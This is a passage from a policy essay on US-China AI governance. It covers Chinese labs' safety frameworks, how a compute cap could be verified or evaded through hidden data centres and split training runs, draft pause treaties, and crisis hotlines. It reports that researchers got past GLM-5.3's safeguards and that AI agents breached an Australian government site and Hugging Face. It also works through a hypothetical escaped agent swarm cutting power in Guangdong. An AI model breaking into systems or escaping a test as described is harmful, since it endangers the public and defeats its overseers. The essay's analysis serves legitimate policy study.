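Washington has sometimes been tougher in practice. Kerry has written separately about the administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models, but a single embargo isn't a rule that another country can adopt. The companies also set a weaker example for Chinese labs than they used to. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

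California and the EU have more rules that China could follow. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. The EU has postponed its AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses by 16 months, but the Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the EU published a code of practice for those models in 2025.

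Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of winning a good rule in one of these places, and that China copies half of such rules and enforces half of those it copies. The campaign then has a 2.5% chance of changing what Chinese labs do. Its 10% chance of changing what Western labs do is a much better reason to run it, and doesn't depend on China copying any rules.

Chinese labs have little Western precedent to follow on open-weight models. The leading Western labs keep their best models closed, and much of their safety planning relies on monitoring users and cutting them off. Tse and colleagues found that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They recommend judging a model by the most dangerous thing a well-resourced team could make it do after modifying it, and setting the thresholds lower than for closed models. They also recommend filtering dangerous material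 out of the training data, because nobody can restore an ability that a model never learned. Much of the research behind this advice is foreign, but a Chinese company and a Chinese nonprofit had to turn it into a plan. The plan is only advisory, and it leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

### Copying in name only

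Even when Chinese companies adopt a good rule, they may not follow it. When Zhang and colleagues wrote, none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety framework it had promised. Eight of the twenty signatories had broken that promise, so the failing isn't only Chinese. But the twelve policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include one from Naver in South Korea and one from G42 in the United Arab Emirates, and none from China. In a survey by Concordia AI, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of any risk tests.

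Two tests from 2025 show that a safety framework may not lead to stronger safeguards when a laboratory tests models it didn't make. In May, Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it couldn't rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached a danger threshold in the company's policy. In July, Shanghai AI Lab couldn't rule out that most of the models it had tested were past the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Its framework calls for stronger safeguards at that point, but the laboratory hadn't made those models and could only recommend more study.

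Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 is harder to judge. The company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). Z.ai first gave the model to vetted security partners for testing, much as Anthropic had given Mythos to trusted defenders. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

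Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect the public only while Z.ai runs the model. Tse and colleagues explain that once anyone can download the weights, only the training still applies, and others can often undo it cheaply. Consistent with this, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models.

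The delay still had some value. Anthropic's trusted defenders had Mythos for more than four months before a comparable model was free to download, while Z.ai's partners had about two weeks with GLM-5.3, or a little longer if they started before the announcement.

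## Whether a verifiable limit or pause needs prior links

Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks of its own accord. A delay of a year or more for every company in both countries would take a limit that both governments kept. Many of the people who want links to Beijing built now have such a limit in mind, and their argument has four premises:

1. Only a limit that both countries keep can prevent some AI catastrophes.
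2. Neither country will keep the limit unless it can check on the other.
3. Checking takes definitions, procedures and trained people that both sides accept.
4. Nobody can improvise these once a crisis has begun.

Anyone who thinks the United States could slow down alone rejects the first premise, though the measured US lead would allow a unilateral pause of only a few months. People who say that engineers can develop monitoring technology without dialogue reject the third premise or the fourth. All four premises assume that Beijing would agree to a limit and that it could make its companies and local officials obey, and two other objections challenge these assumptions. If either assumption is false, people could spend years preparing checks for an agreement that never comes or doesn't hold.

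### A promise that neither side could check

The second premise has a precedent. When Xi visited the United States in September 2015, the two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

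Suppose an American jet engine maker traces the theft of its designs to a computer in Shanghai. To prove a breach, Washington would have to show that the Chinese government ordered the theft or knew about it, and that the thieves meant to help a company rather than the air force. The evidence would be in Chinese files, and if American spies had obtained it, they wouldn't want to say how. China would have the same trouble proving a complaint about American hackers.

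Better links wouldn't have fixed this. At the same summit, the two governments agreed to set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline, but talking couldn't settle the meaning of the words they had chosen. A promise not to train "dangerous" models would probably fail in the same way. Kimmel points out that Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI could be about protecting users or about protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats.

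### How to check a cap on training compute

A cap on training compute limits how many calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), a developer may use to train a model. Because the cap is a number, it is easier to check than an intention. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI can't do without it. The chips also come from very few suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

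The two governments would first have to agree on what to count. If the rules measure data centres in Nvidia H100 chips, the governments would have to decide how many of Huawei's chips equal one H100. They would also have to decide whether the cap covers further training of a model that existed before the agreement.

Companies and governments would then declare their large data centres and what they had used them for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into four questions. Did the declared training runs happen as described? Did they obey the rules? Did the declared data centres do anything else? Does anyone have undeclared data centres?

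Outsiders can help most with finding undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. These sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment, because a building of 2,000 square metres doesn't normally have an array of cooling towers. Smaller sites are harder to find, because 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis by an outside researcher, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

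Sales records help too. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. But they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government is trying to conceal them.

A foreign government needs devices inside a known data centre to learn what the centre is doing. Baker and colleagues describe taps that record a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure how much power the chips draw. Inspectors could also repeat random segments of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust. If the results don't match, or if the chips used more power than the declared work needs, the operator may be hiding something.

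With these devices, the Chinese operator would worry that an American sensor was stealing its model, and the Americans would worry that the operator had tampered with the sensor. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design, which they might develop together. Each side would scan the devices and take apart a random sample. A precise check could require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Security features built into the chips would avoid that work, but their record is poor. In 2020, for instance, researchers including a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module.

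The checks will eventually find something odd, such as a data centre that appears to draw 5% more power than it should. The operator may be running a secret training job, or the sensor may be faulty. Baker and colleagues propose first asking for an explanation, then escalating to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary site shutdown and partial penalties. If the two sides have no agreed way to ask, the inspecting government has to ignore the oddity or make an accusation.

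The table divides the work into what one country can do from outside the other and what needs the other's consent. It draws mainly on Baker and colleagues and on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Step | What a country can do from outside | What needs the other side's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Define the cap | Draft its own version | Agreeing on what counts as training and how to compare chips |
| Declare chips and data centres | Compare declarations with known chip sales | The declarations themselves, and access to suppliers' records |
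| Find undeclared sites | Use satellites, spies and informants | Electricity records, flights overhead and visits to suspect buildings |
| Monitor how chips are used | Very little, apart from spying | Sensors and data taps that both sides have vetted |
| Inspect | Nothing | Entry to data centres and interviews with staff |
| Resolve disputes | Make accusations and impose sanctions | Explanations, follow-up visits and temporary shutdowns |

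China's consent is therefore necessary for almost everything except the search for large hidden sites. How much that matters depends on how low the cap is.

### A draft agreement with a low cap

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the American institute MIRI published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would forbid training another model on that scale.

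Anyone with more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The United States and China would start as the only members of the council that governs the agreement, and changes to it would need the consent of every member. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips. If it tried to build a superintelligence anyway, the others could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them.

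The cap is low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, but a low cap is much harder to check from abroad. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, sets its ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. The next table shows how long a hidden site would take to break each cap at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume.

| H100s at the hidden site | Can satellites find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
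|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, unless the owner conceals it well | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner conceals it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Not reliably | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | No | 4 months | 320 years |

Satellites and spies could do much of the monitoring for the higher cap, because a site small enough to escape them would take decades to exceed it. A cheat with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed the lower cap in less than two weeks. Only inspections, sales records and informants could find that building, and most of these depend on Chinese cooperation.

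But a high cap doesn't stay safe for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over six years, a training run at the lower cap would match what a run at the higher cap can produce today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. Satellites can't detect this research, so the draft relies on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to enforce the ban.

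Scher and colleagues also sketch how two governments could get from their current relationship to the treaty. In the first stage, the presidents declare that they won't use AI for certain purposes or be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips and researching ways to verify limits. In the second stage, senior AI and cybersecurity officials get secure lines to each other, and the governments exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other before large training runs. They negotiate the ban and test the monitoring only in the third stage, and the treaty takes effect in the fourth. The remaining stages are for making superintelligence safe and then building it.

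Communication lines thus come before limits in this sequence. This is weak evidence that they have to, because Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. They based it on how earlier arms control agreements developed, but two frightened governments might skip a stage. The sequence is still useful for measuring progress. By December 2026 the Lima statement on nuclear weapons had covered part of the first stage, and the promised incident line would cover part of the second.

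### Plan A

The best-known plan for a joint slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters also wrote the AI 2027 scenario. It describes year by year what they think governments should do. They expect that, without decisive action, somebody would build a superintelligence in 2030. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Kimmel summarises the early steps as agreements to declare compute and to pause AI training by 2029.

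*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the deal would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and use power consumption and customer records to find the existing ones. They then move the chips to "whitesites", data centres that each side lets the other audit. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same speed. In the mid-2030s, they stop at models about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

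The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. For a country with a million chips, roughly the number that Epoch AI attributes to China, the missing 1.5% would be 15,000 chips. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could exceed MIRI's cap in under a day. Plan A allows for this because, by its calculation, a country that cheated would need more than ten years to turn the hidden chips into a decisive advantage. That calculation is shaky. *Additional research for Plan A* says that its authors disagreed about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

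Alexander calls the deal "trustless", meaning that each country would gain from it even if the other cheated as much as it could. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the two countries would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He is right, and his list nearly matches what American and Chinese specialists would have to work out together. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the systems don't exist yet, and core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring hasn't started or is behind schedule.

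There is also little time to prepare. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. For a pause at the start of 2029, engineers would have to begin by 2027 or 2028, and earlier if Chinese engineers had to approve the design before mass production.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has since put less weight on starting with a deal. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, he says the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones. His argument challenges the first premise, but only until Chinese labs catch up. Before then, the United States would need China's answer and a way to tell whether an acceptance was genuine.

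### Whether Beijing would accept a limit

Kimmel suspects that Beijing would reject a deal like Plan A, which it may see as a covert attempt to contain China's rise. Arms control depends on openness and restraint, and China has been reluctant to offer either. In nuclear weapons, it appears to be racing to match the United States instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. If Chinese leaders treat AI the same way, they will try to catch up before they discuss caps.

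Plan A predicts the opposite, because it holds that China is losing the AI race and would gain from an enforced tie. Kimmel's argument has better evidence, because it draws on what Chinese leaders have done, while Plan A reasons about what they ought to want. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because China can build more warheads if it decides to but can't quickly close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. A leader who doubts he can catch up has more reason to accept a tie, provided he believes the race matters.

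He might still object that an equal cap on training would favor the United States. MIRI's draft lets countries keep using existing models, and the United States has far more chips, so it could run many more copies. A Chinese negotiator would probably ask for chips in return, which is the trade Washington rejected in 2024.

MIRI's July 2026 memo of Chinese statements is the best collection of evidence on the other side. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called reckless competition between countries a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible".

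None of them accepted a cap on compute, foreign inspectors or a pause. Zhang's stop button could just mean a company's ability to switch off its own model. Ding wanted the rules made under the United Nations, which the Trump administration opposes. The clearest warnings in the memo come from scientists such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He signed a 2023 open letter asking labs to pause giant AI experiments, but he can't commit the government to anything. MIRI chose the statements because they were promising, so the memo can't show how typical they are. MIRI's researchers wrote in the draft agreement that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

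The statements do have some value as evidence because they suggest that a limit wouldn't contradict what China's leaders have said. Beijing could describe a cap as the stop button that Zhang asked for.

Kimmel also polled 13 people before the September 2026 summit. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six took part in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics for an official dialogue by importance and likelihood of progress. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny, drawn from Kimmel's contacts and people they recommended, and it measures their expectations of Beijing rather than Beijing's own views. But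 the former officials have experience of such talks, and their pessimism about much easier topics than a training ban makes a ban soon look less likely.

Preparation can be worthwhile even when agreement is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both governments will want a limit in the next five years, and that earlier technical work would raise the chance of the limit holding from 20% to 40%. The work would add two percentage points to the chance of a limit that holds. If the limit prevented a catastrophe, that would be a large benefit from a few years of meetings between engineers. If the chance of agreement is one in a thousand, the gain shrinks to a fiftieth of a percentage point, and almost any other safety project looks better. These numbers are invented, but they show why a funder's estimate of Beijing's willingness matters more here than any detail of sensor design.

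### Enforcing a limit inside China

Some treaty plans rely on institutions that China doesn't have. *A Narrow Path* would halt the most powerful models for 20 years and have each country set up a regulator, independent of politicians, to license lesser training runs and close down companies that cheat. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, so they couldn't stop a secret project if the Party's leaders decided it was worth the risk.

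Local officials may cheat on a limit even when national leaders sincerely intend to keep it. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against smog, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling air monitors. Provincial officials who were proud of a local AI lab might give inspectors a false list of buildings. Companies could also divide a training run into pieces that each fell below the cap, then combine the results.

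This is a good objection to relying on a Chinese regulator's word, but a weaker one to MIRI's draft or Plan A, which would have foreign inspectors and devices check the chips directly. China already accepts some checks of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear facilities there, working with Chinese bodies in party-led ministries. The cheating on smog declined once Beijing bypassed local governments and sent its own inspectors, so the central government can enforce a rule it cares about.

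The danger of local cheating is a reason to have links. If American inspectors find 2,000 undeclared chips in Shandong, they need to know whether Beijing put them there. Baker and colleagues suggest that prompt reporting could help answer this. A government with a good channel should hear of a breach on its own territory before foreigners do, so if it reports the breach, it probably wasn't responsible. Suspicion is more reasonable if it says nothing.

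No link can stop a government, Chinese or otherwise, from leaving an agreement that no longer suits it. Alexander notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A includes measures to deter withdrawal. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the Kokotajlo interview, each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. They could also build data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The two governments would have to trust each other more than they do now to agree to such measures.

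### Building the tools without talking

A funder who accepts all of this could still decide to pay American engineers instead of funding dialogue with Beijing, because some work on verification doesn't require that dialogue. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the United States could put in place in about a year to enforce its export controls. The checks would show whether exported chips were still where they should be, who was using them and whether the work was prohibited. American officials, exporters or independent auditors could run them, and Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could later help to monitor an international agreement. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that an American national laboratory develop ways to verify a treaty.

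The objection is largely right about research. Early work on verification can make a later agreement more likely by lowering its cost and easing worries about security, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025). One government can do much of that work by itself, and hiring another engineer would probably help solve many of the remaining technical problems more than holding another conference would.

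But tools built by one side have two gaps. First, export checks cover only the chips that America sells, and Huawei makes its own. To learn how much power a Huawei chip draws when training a model, an American team would need some of the chips and preferably help from people who use them. Second, a Chinese data centre won't install a sealed American device just because its makers say it is harmless. Its engineers will want to examine the design, and they may insist on changes that a team working alone would have to make after finishing the device. A small group of hardware specialists from both countries, testing one sensor together, would do more to close these gaps than a standing dialogue between senior officials, which neither gap requires.

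Whether that group has to start before a crisis depends on the kind of limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, lists work that must start early, including developing data centres that both sides trust and a system for tracking chips. A cap that prevented large training runs but allowed ordinary AI services would need most of that list, because inspectors would have to tell whether chips were being used for training or for those services.

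A total shutdown is much easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten propose it as the fallback for any site whose work inspectors can't verify. The operator cuts the power, and somebody confirms that it stays off. Two frightened governments could arrange this for the largest data centres with inspectors and electricity meters, without new technology. But it would also stop every ordinary service running on those chips, so neither government could keep it up for long, and the sensors needed to restore power safely would still be a year or two away. Before starting, each government would also need a list of the other's data centres and permission for its inspectors to enter them.

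## Whether a crisis hotline would work

If a dangerous model gets loose, whether or not a limit is in force, the US and Chinese governments will have to deal with each other during the emergency. A hotline lets one government tell the other what has happened, what it is doing about it and what it did not intend, before the other acts on a guess. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) gives the example of an American military drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military would want its Chinese counterpart to know that nobody had ordered what the drone did next.

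The United States has had a crisis hotline to Moscow since 1963 and one to Beijing since 1998. Moscow used its hotline, but Beijing has usually not answered American calls.

### The line to Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington sent messages home by telegram. A messenger carried each one to the Western Union office, and the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his staff could only pray the man wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way. The crisis nearly ended in nuclear war, and in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line.

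The line carried text, not speech, so that each side could read a message carefully before replying. It was used dozens of times, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). In 1971 the two governments signed an agreement that covered using the line to report accidents with nuclear weapons and giving notice of planned missile launches. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. These are open day and night and exchange notices required by arms control treaties, so the staff regularly practise what they would have to do in an emergency.

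Caspar Weinberger, then the US defense secretary, said in 1983 that the US-Soviet hotline was "invaluable in major crises". Outsiders can't easily check this because, as Ruhl points out, most crisis messages are classified and nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without a hotline. Leaders used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967 and over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. A hotline can clear up a misunderstanding, but there was none between the two governments over Afghanistan, and the Soviet army stayed there for nine years.

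### Twenty-five years of calls to Beijing

The United States and China announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in April 1998. They had begun negotiating it after a military confrontation in the Taiwan Strait in 1996.

In May 1999, American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin, who refused to speak to him for several days and suspended contacts between the two militaries. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Freeman and McFarland report that China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. Elmgren and Koh, in their proposal for an AI incident channel, write that calls on the hotline went unanswered. Both accounts may be right, because the ambassador could have called the ministry without using the presidential hotline.

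The two defence ministries agreed to set up their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. A caller must give 48 hours' notice, so the line is better suited to scheduled calls than to emergencies. In 2016 the crew of a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged the US Navy's radio messages asking for it back, and then ignored them. Nobody seems to have used the defence line during the incident. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, neither the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor America's top general, Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart. In February 2023 Austin tried the line after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country. American officials had thought the line was meant for this kind of incident, but China refused the call, and its defence ministry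 said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

The line did work in the autumn of 2020. Chinese commanders feared that President Trump would attack China shortly before the American election. Milley used the line to reassure his counterpart, reportedly telling him that he would call before any American attack.

China gave a prompt and useful answer in only one of these six episodes. This record probably understates how well the lines work, because the press tends to report refused calls, while successful ones may stay secret. But it is still very poor for lines that exist only for use in a crisis.

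### The maritime agreement

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 1998, has done better. Under it, their militaries meet to discuss the safety of ships and aircraft that come close to each other. Godek and Elmgren use it as their model for a standing dialogue on AI. They think mechanisms like it survive when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow, and both sides see some practical or strategic value in attending. The maritime agreement meets all these conditions, because American and Chinese ships often encounter each other at sea and neither navy wants a collision that its government didn't choose.

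China called off the agreement's meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they didn't resume until April 2024. But the two militaries could then return to the existing agreement instead of negotiating a new one. The participants have an easier task than someone answering a hotline, because they discuss past encounters at a meeting both sides have prepared for and don't have to decide anything within hours. The agreement is therefore good evidence that a standing dialogue on AI could last, but not that Beijing would answer an urgent call.

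Another weakness, according to the Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*, is that the existing military agreements set rules for routine operations by ships and aircraft but do nothing to prepare the senior leaders who would make the decisions in a serious crisis. The paper, which draws on years of unofficial talks about crises, recommends permanent working groups of civilian and military officials, who would learn how the other side makes decisions and write manuals for handling a crisis.

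### Designs for an AI line

The most detailed designs come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank where Elmgren and Koh work. Their design has three tiers, which would set when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. The tiers build on distinctions the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them.

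Elmgren and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies, because they expect political shocks to disrupt military ones more. The State Department could lead for the United States, since it already runs the American end of the nuclear centres, with technical help from CAISI, the government's testing centre, which has agreements with the main labs. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the internet regulator, the CAC, which could pass a warning to technical staff without first going through political leaders. Civilian status may protect the channel less than they hope, since China suspended its climate talks with the United States in August 2022 as well as the military ones.

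The channel would also carry regular messages when there is no emergency. Ruhl proposes an agreement to give notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI, and this could supply those messages. The notices would keep the staff in practice, as treaty notices do at the nuclear centres, but neither government is likely to reveal its training plans soon. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information. That would be easier to agree on and would give the staff the same practice.

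Elmgren and Koh want the channel to carry only technical facts, not discussions of blame, and would leave clearly hostile acts by a government to other channels. This rule would keep accusations off the line, but it causes a problem in the first hours of a crisis, when nobody knows whether an attack is hostile. The players in RAND's exercises needed to know that before they could choose between cooperating with China and threatening it. A reasonable compromise would be to let each government report its own models' part in an incident and leave arguments about blame to the ambassadors.

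Godek and Elmgren's standing dialogue would support the hotline by settling definitions and procedures and by reviewing incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as Ruhl's drone.

The table compares these designs with what the two governments had made public by early December 2026.

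| Question | The IAPS designs | What the governments have announced |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | A "serious" incident, without a definition |
| Whose models does it cover? | Any model, including stolen or misused ones | Each country's own, according to Bessent |
| Who runs it? | State Department and CAISI; foreign ministry and CAC | Nothing |
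| How fast must the other side respond? | No fixed time, since the channel is voluntary, but faster than existing lines allow | Nothing |
| Who uses it on ordinary days? | The same staff, for regular exchanges | Nothing |
| What happens after an alert? | The standing dialogue reviews the incident | Nothing |

### The terms of the 2026 channel

On 20 September, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal. That was sensible, given how the dispute over chips had harmed the Geneva talks. Less than a week later, each government announced the channel in a single sentence. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure,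 a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. Such measures have no verification or enforcement, but a warning can be useful without them.

In his New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). If it only carries such alerts, it has two gaps. First, the victim of an attack may notice it before the other side does and want to ask a question. An alert system doesn't obviously allow that, although the "communication channel" in the September texts would. Second, a criminal gang could download a Chinese model and run it on computers in a third country, and it isn't clear that Beijing would have to report that or would even know about it.

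Bessent was describing American expectations. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary omitted the checks on new models and the human authority over major decisions that he put on the agenda. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident calls for a warning. Without them, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

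The line is probably not running yet. In his November speech, Bessent still spoke of it as something to be set up. When he listed the Shenzhen summit's achievements in an interview ten days later, he talked about human involvement in military decisions, but AsiaOne's report of the interview doesn't mention the line. Neither government seems to have announced since then that the line is working. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

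Both governments will also need to hear about incidents from companies. Al-Sayed notes that the nuclear centres were designed for governments reporting on their own actions. The American government owns its missiles and knows when it will test one, but it doesn't own the AI models. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If a breach of a Chinese system went unreported for that long, the hotline would be no help, however well its operators had practised.

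### One incident, worked through twice

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Suppose that a similar swarm escapes from a test at an American lab and breaks into the network of a power company in Guangdong. The table shows how the incident would unfold with each of two different hotlines, assuming in both cases that the lab notices after two hours and tells the American government at once.

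| Hours since the break-in | Staff use the line every week | The line exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agents cut off power to part of Guangzhou. | The same happens. |
| 2 | The lab spots its agents' traffic and calls CAISI. | The same happens. |
| 3 | An American duty officer sends the agreed form. It names the model, lists the internet addresses it is attacking from, and says that nobody ordered the attack and that the lab is shutting the agents down. A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt, as she does every week. | Officials at CAISI, the State Department and the Treasury discuss whether this is an "incident" and who should tell Beijing. |
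| 5 | Engineers in Guangdong block the addresses, and power starts to return. | Engineers in Guangdong trace the attack to American computers and report that the United States is attacking. |
| 9 | China's leaders hear about the attack and the American warning at the same time. | The US embassy gives the foreign ministry a note. The official who takes it can't judge the technical details and sends it upwards. |
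| 14 | Beijing has made no political reply, but its engineers ask over the line whether the agents have copied themselves elsewhere. The lab answers. | China's leaders read the note. It came four hours after their own engineers had blamed America, so it looks like an excuse. |
| 24 | The foreign ministry condemns American carelessness in public. | The Chinese military is preparing a cyberattack in return. |

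China's leaders are angry in both versions, but in the first they have a reason to believe the Americans. The warning arrived before anyone in China had traced the attack, and the engineers could test it by blocking the addresses. A government that had ordered the attack would be unlikely to give its victim the means to stop it, although it might give up some of the addresses to hide its role.

The first version depends on how quickly the lab reports. If the lab had taken the full 24 hours that California allows for reporting an imminent danger to life, the American officer would have had nothing to send until the end of the period the table covers, and the better hotline would have made no difference.

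A hotline also depends on leaders having hours to respond. Experts in an unofficial US-China dialogue warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, Baptista and Chen report. That is too little time for an officer to fill in and send a form and for a president to read the reply. The same experts propose a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI, but two of their other proposals would help more in this case. They want nuclear systems to be off limits and humans to control any cyberattack with serious consequences, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

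In slower incidents, a hotline would work only if a lab reports in time and the Chinese side then passes the warning to someone who can use it. If we invent a 50% chance for the first step and a 30% chance for the second once the first has happened, the hotline would work in 15% of these incidents. Doubling either probability would double the result, and the American government could raise the first without China's cooperation by making its labs report faster.

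### Whether Beijing would answer

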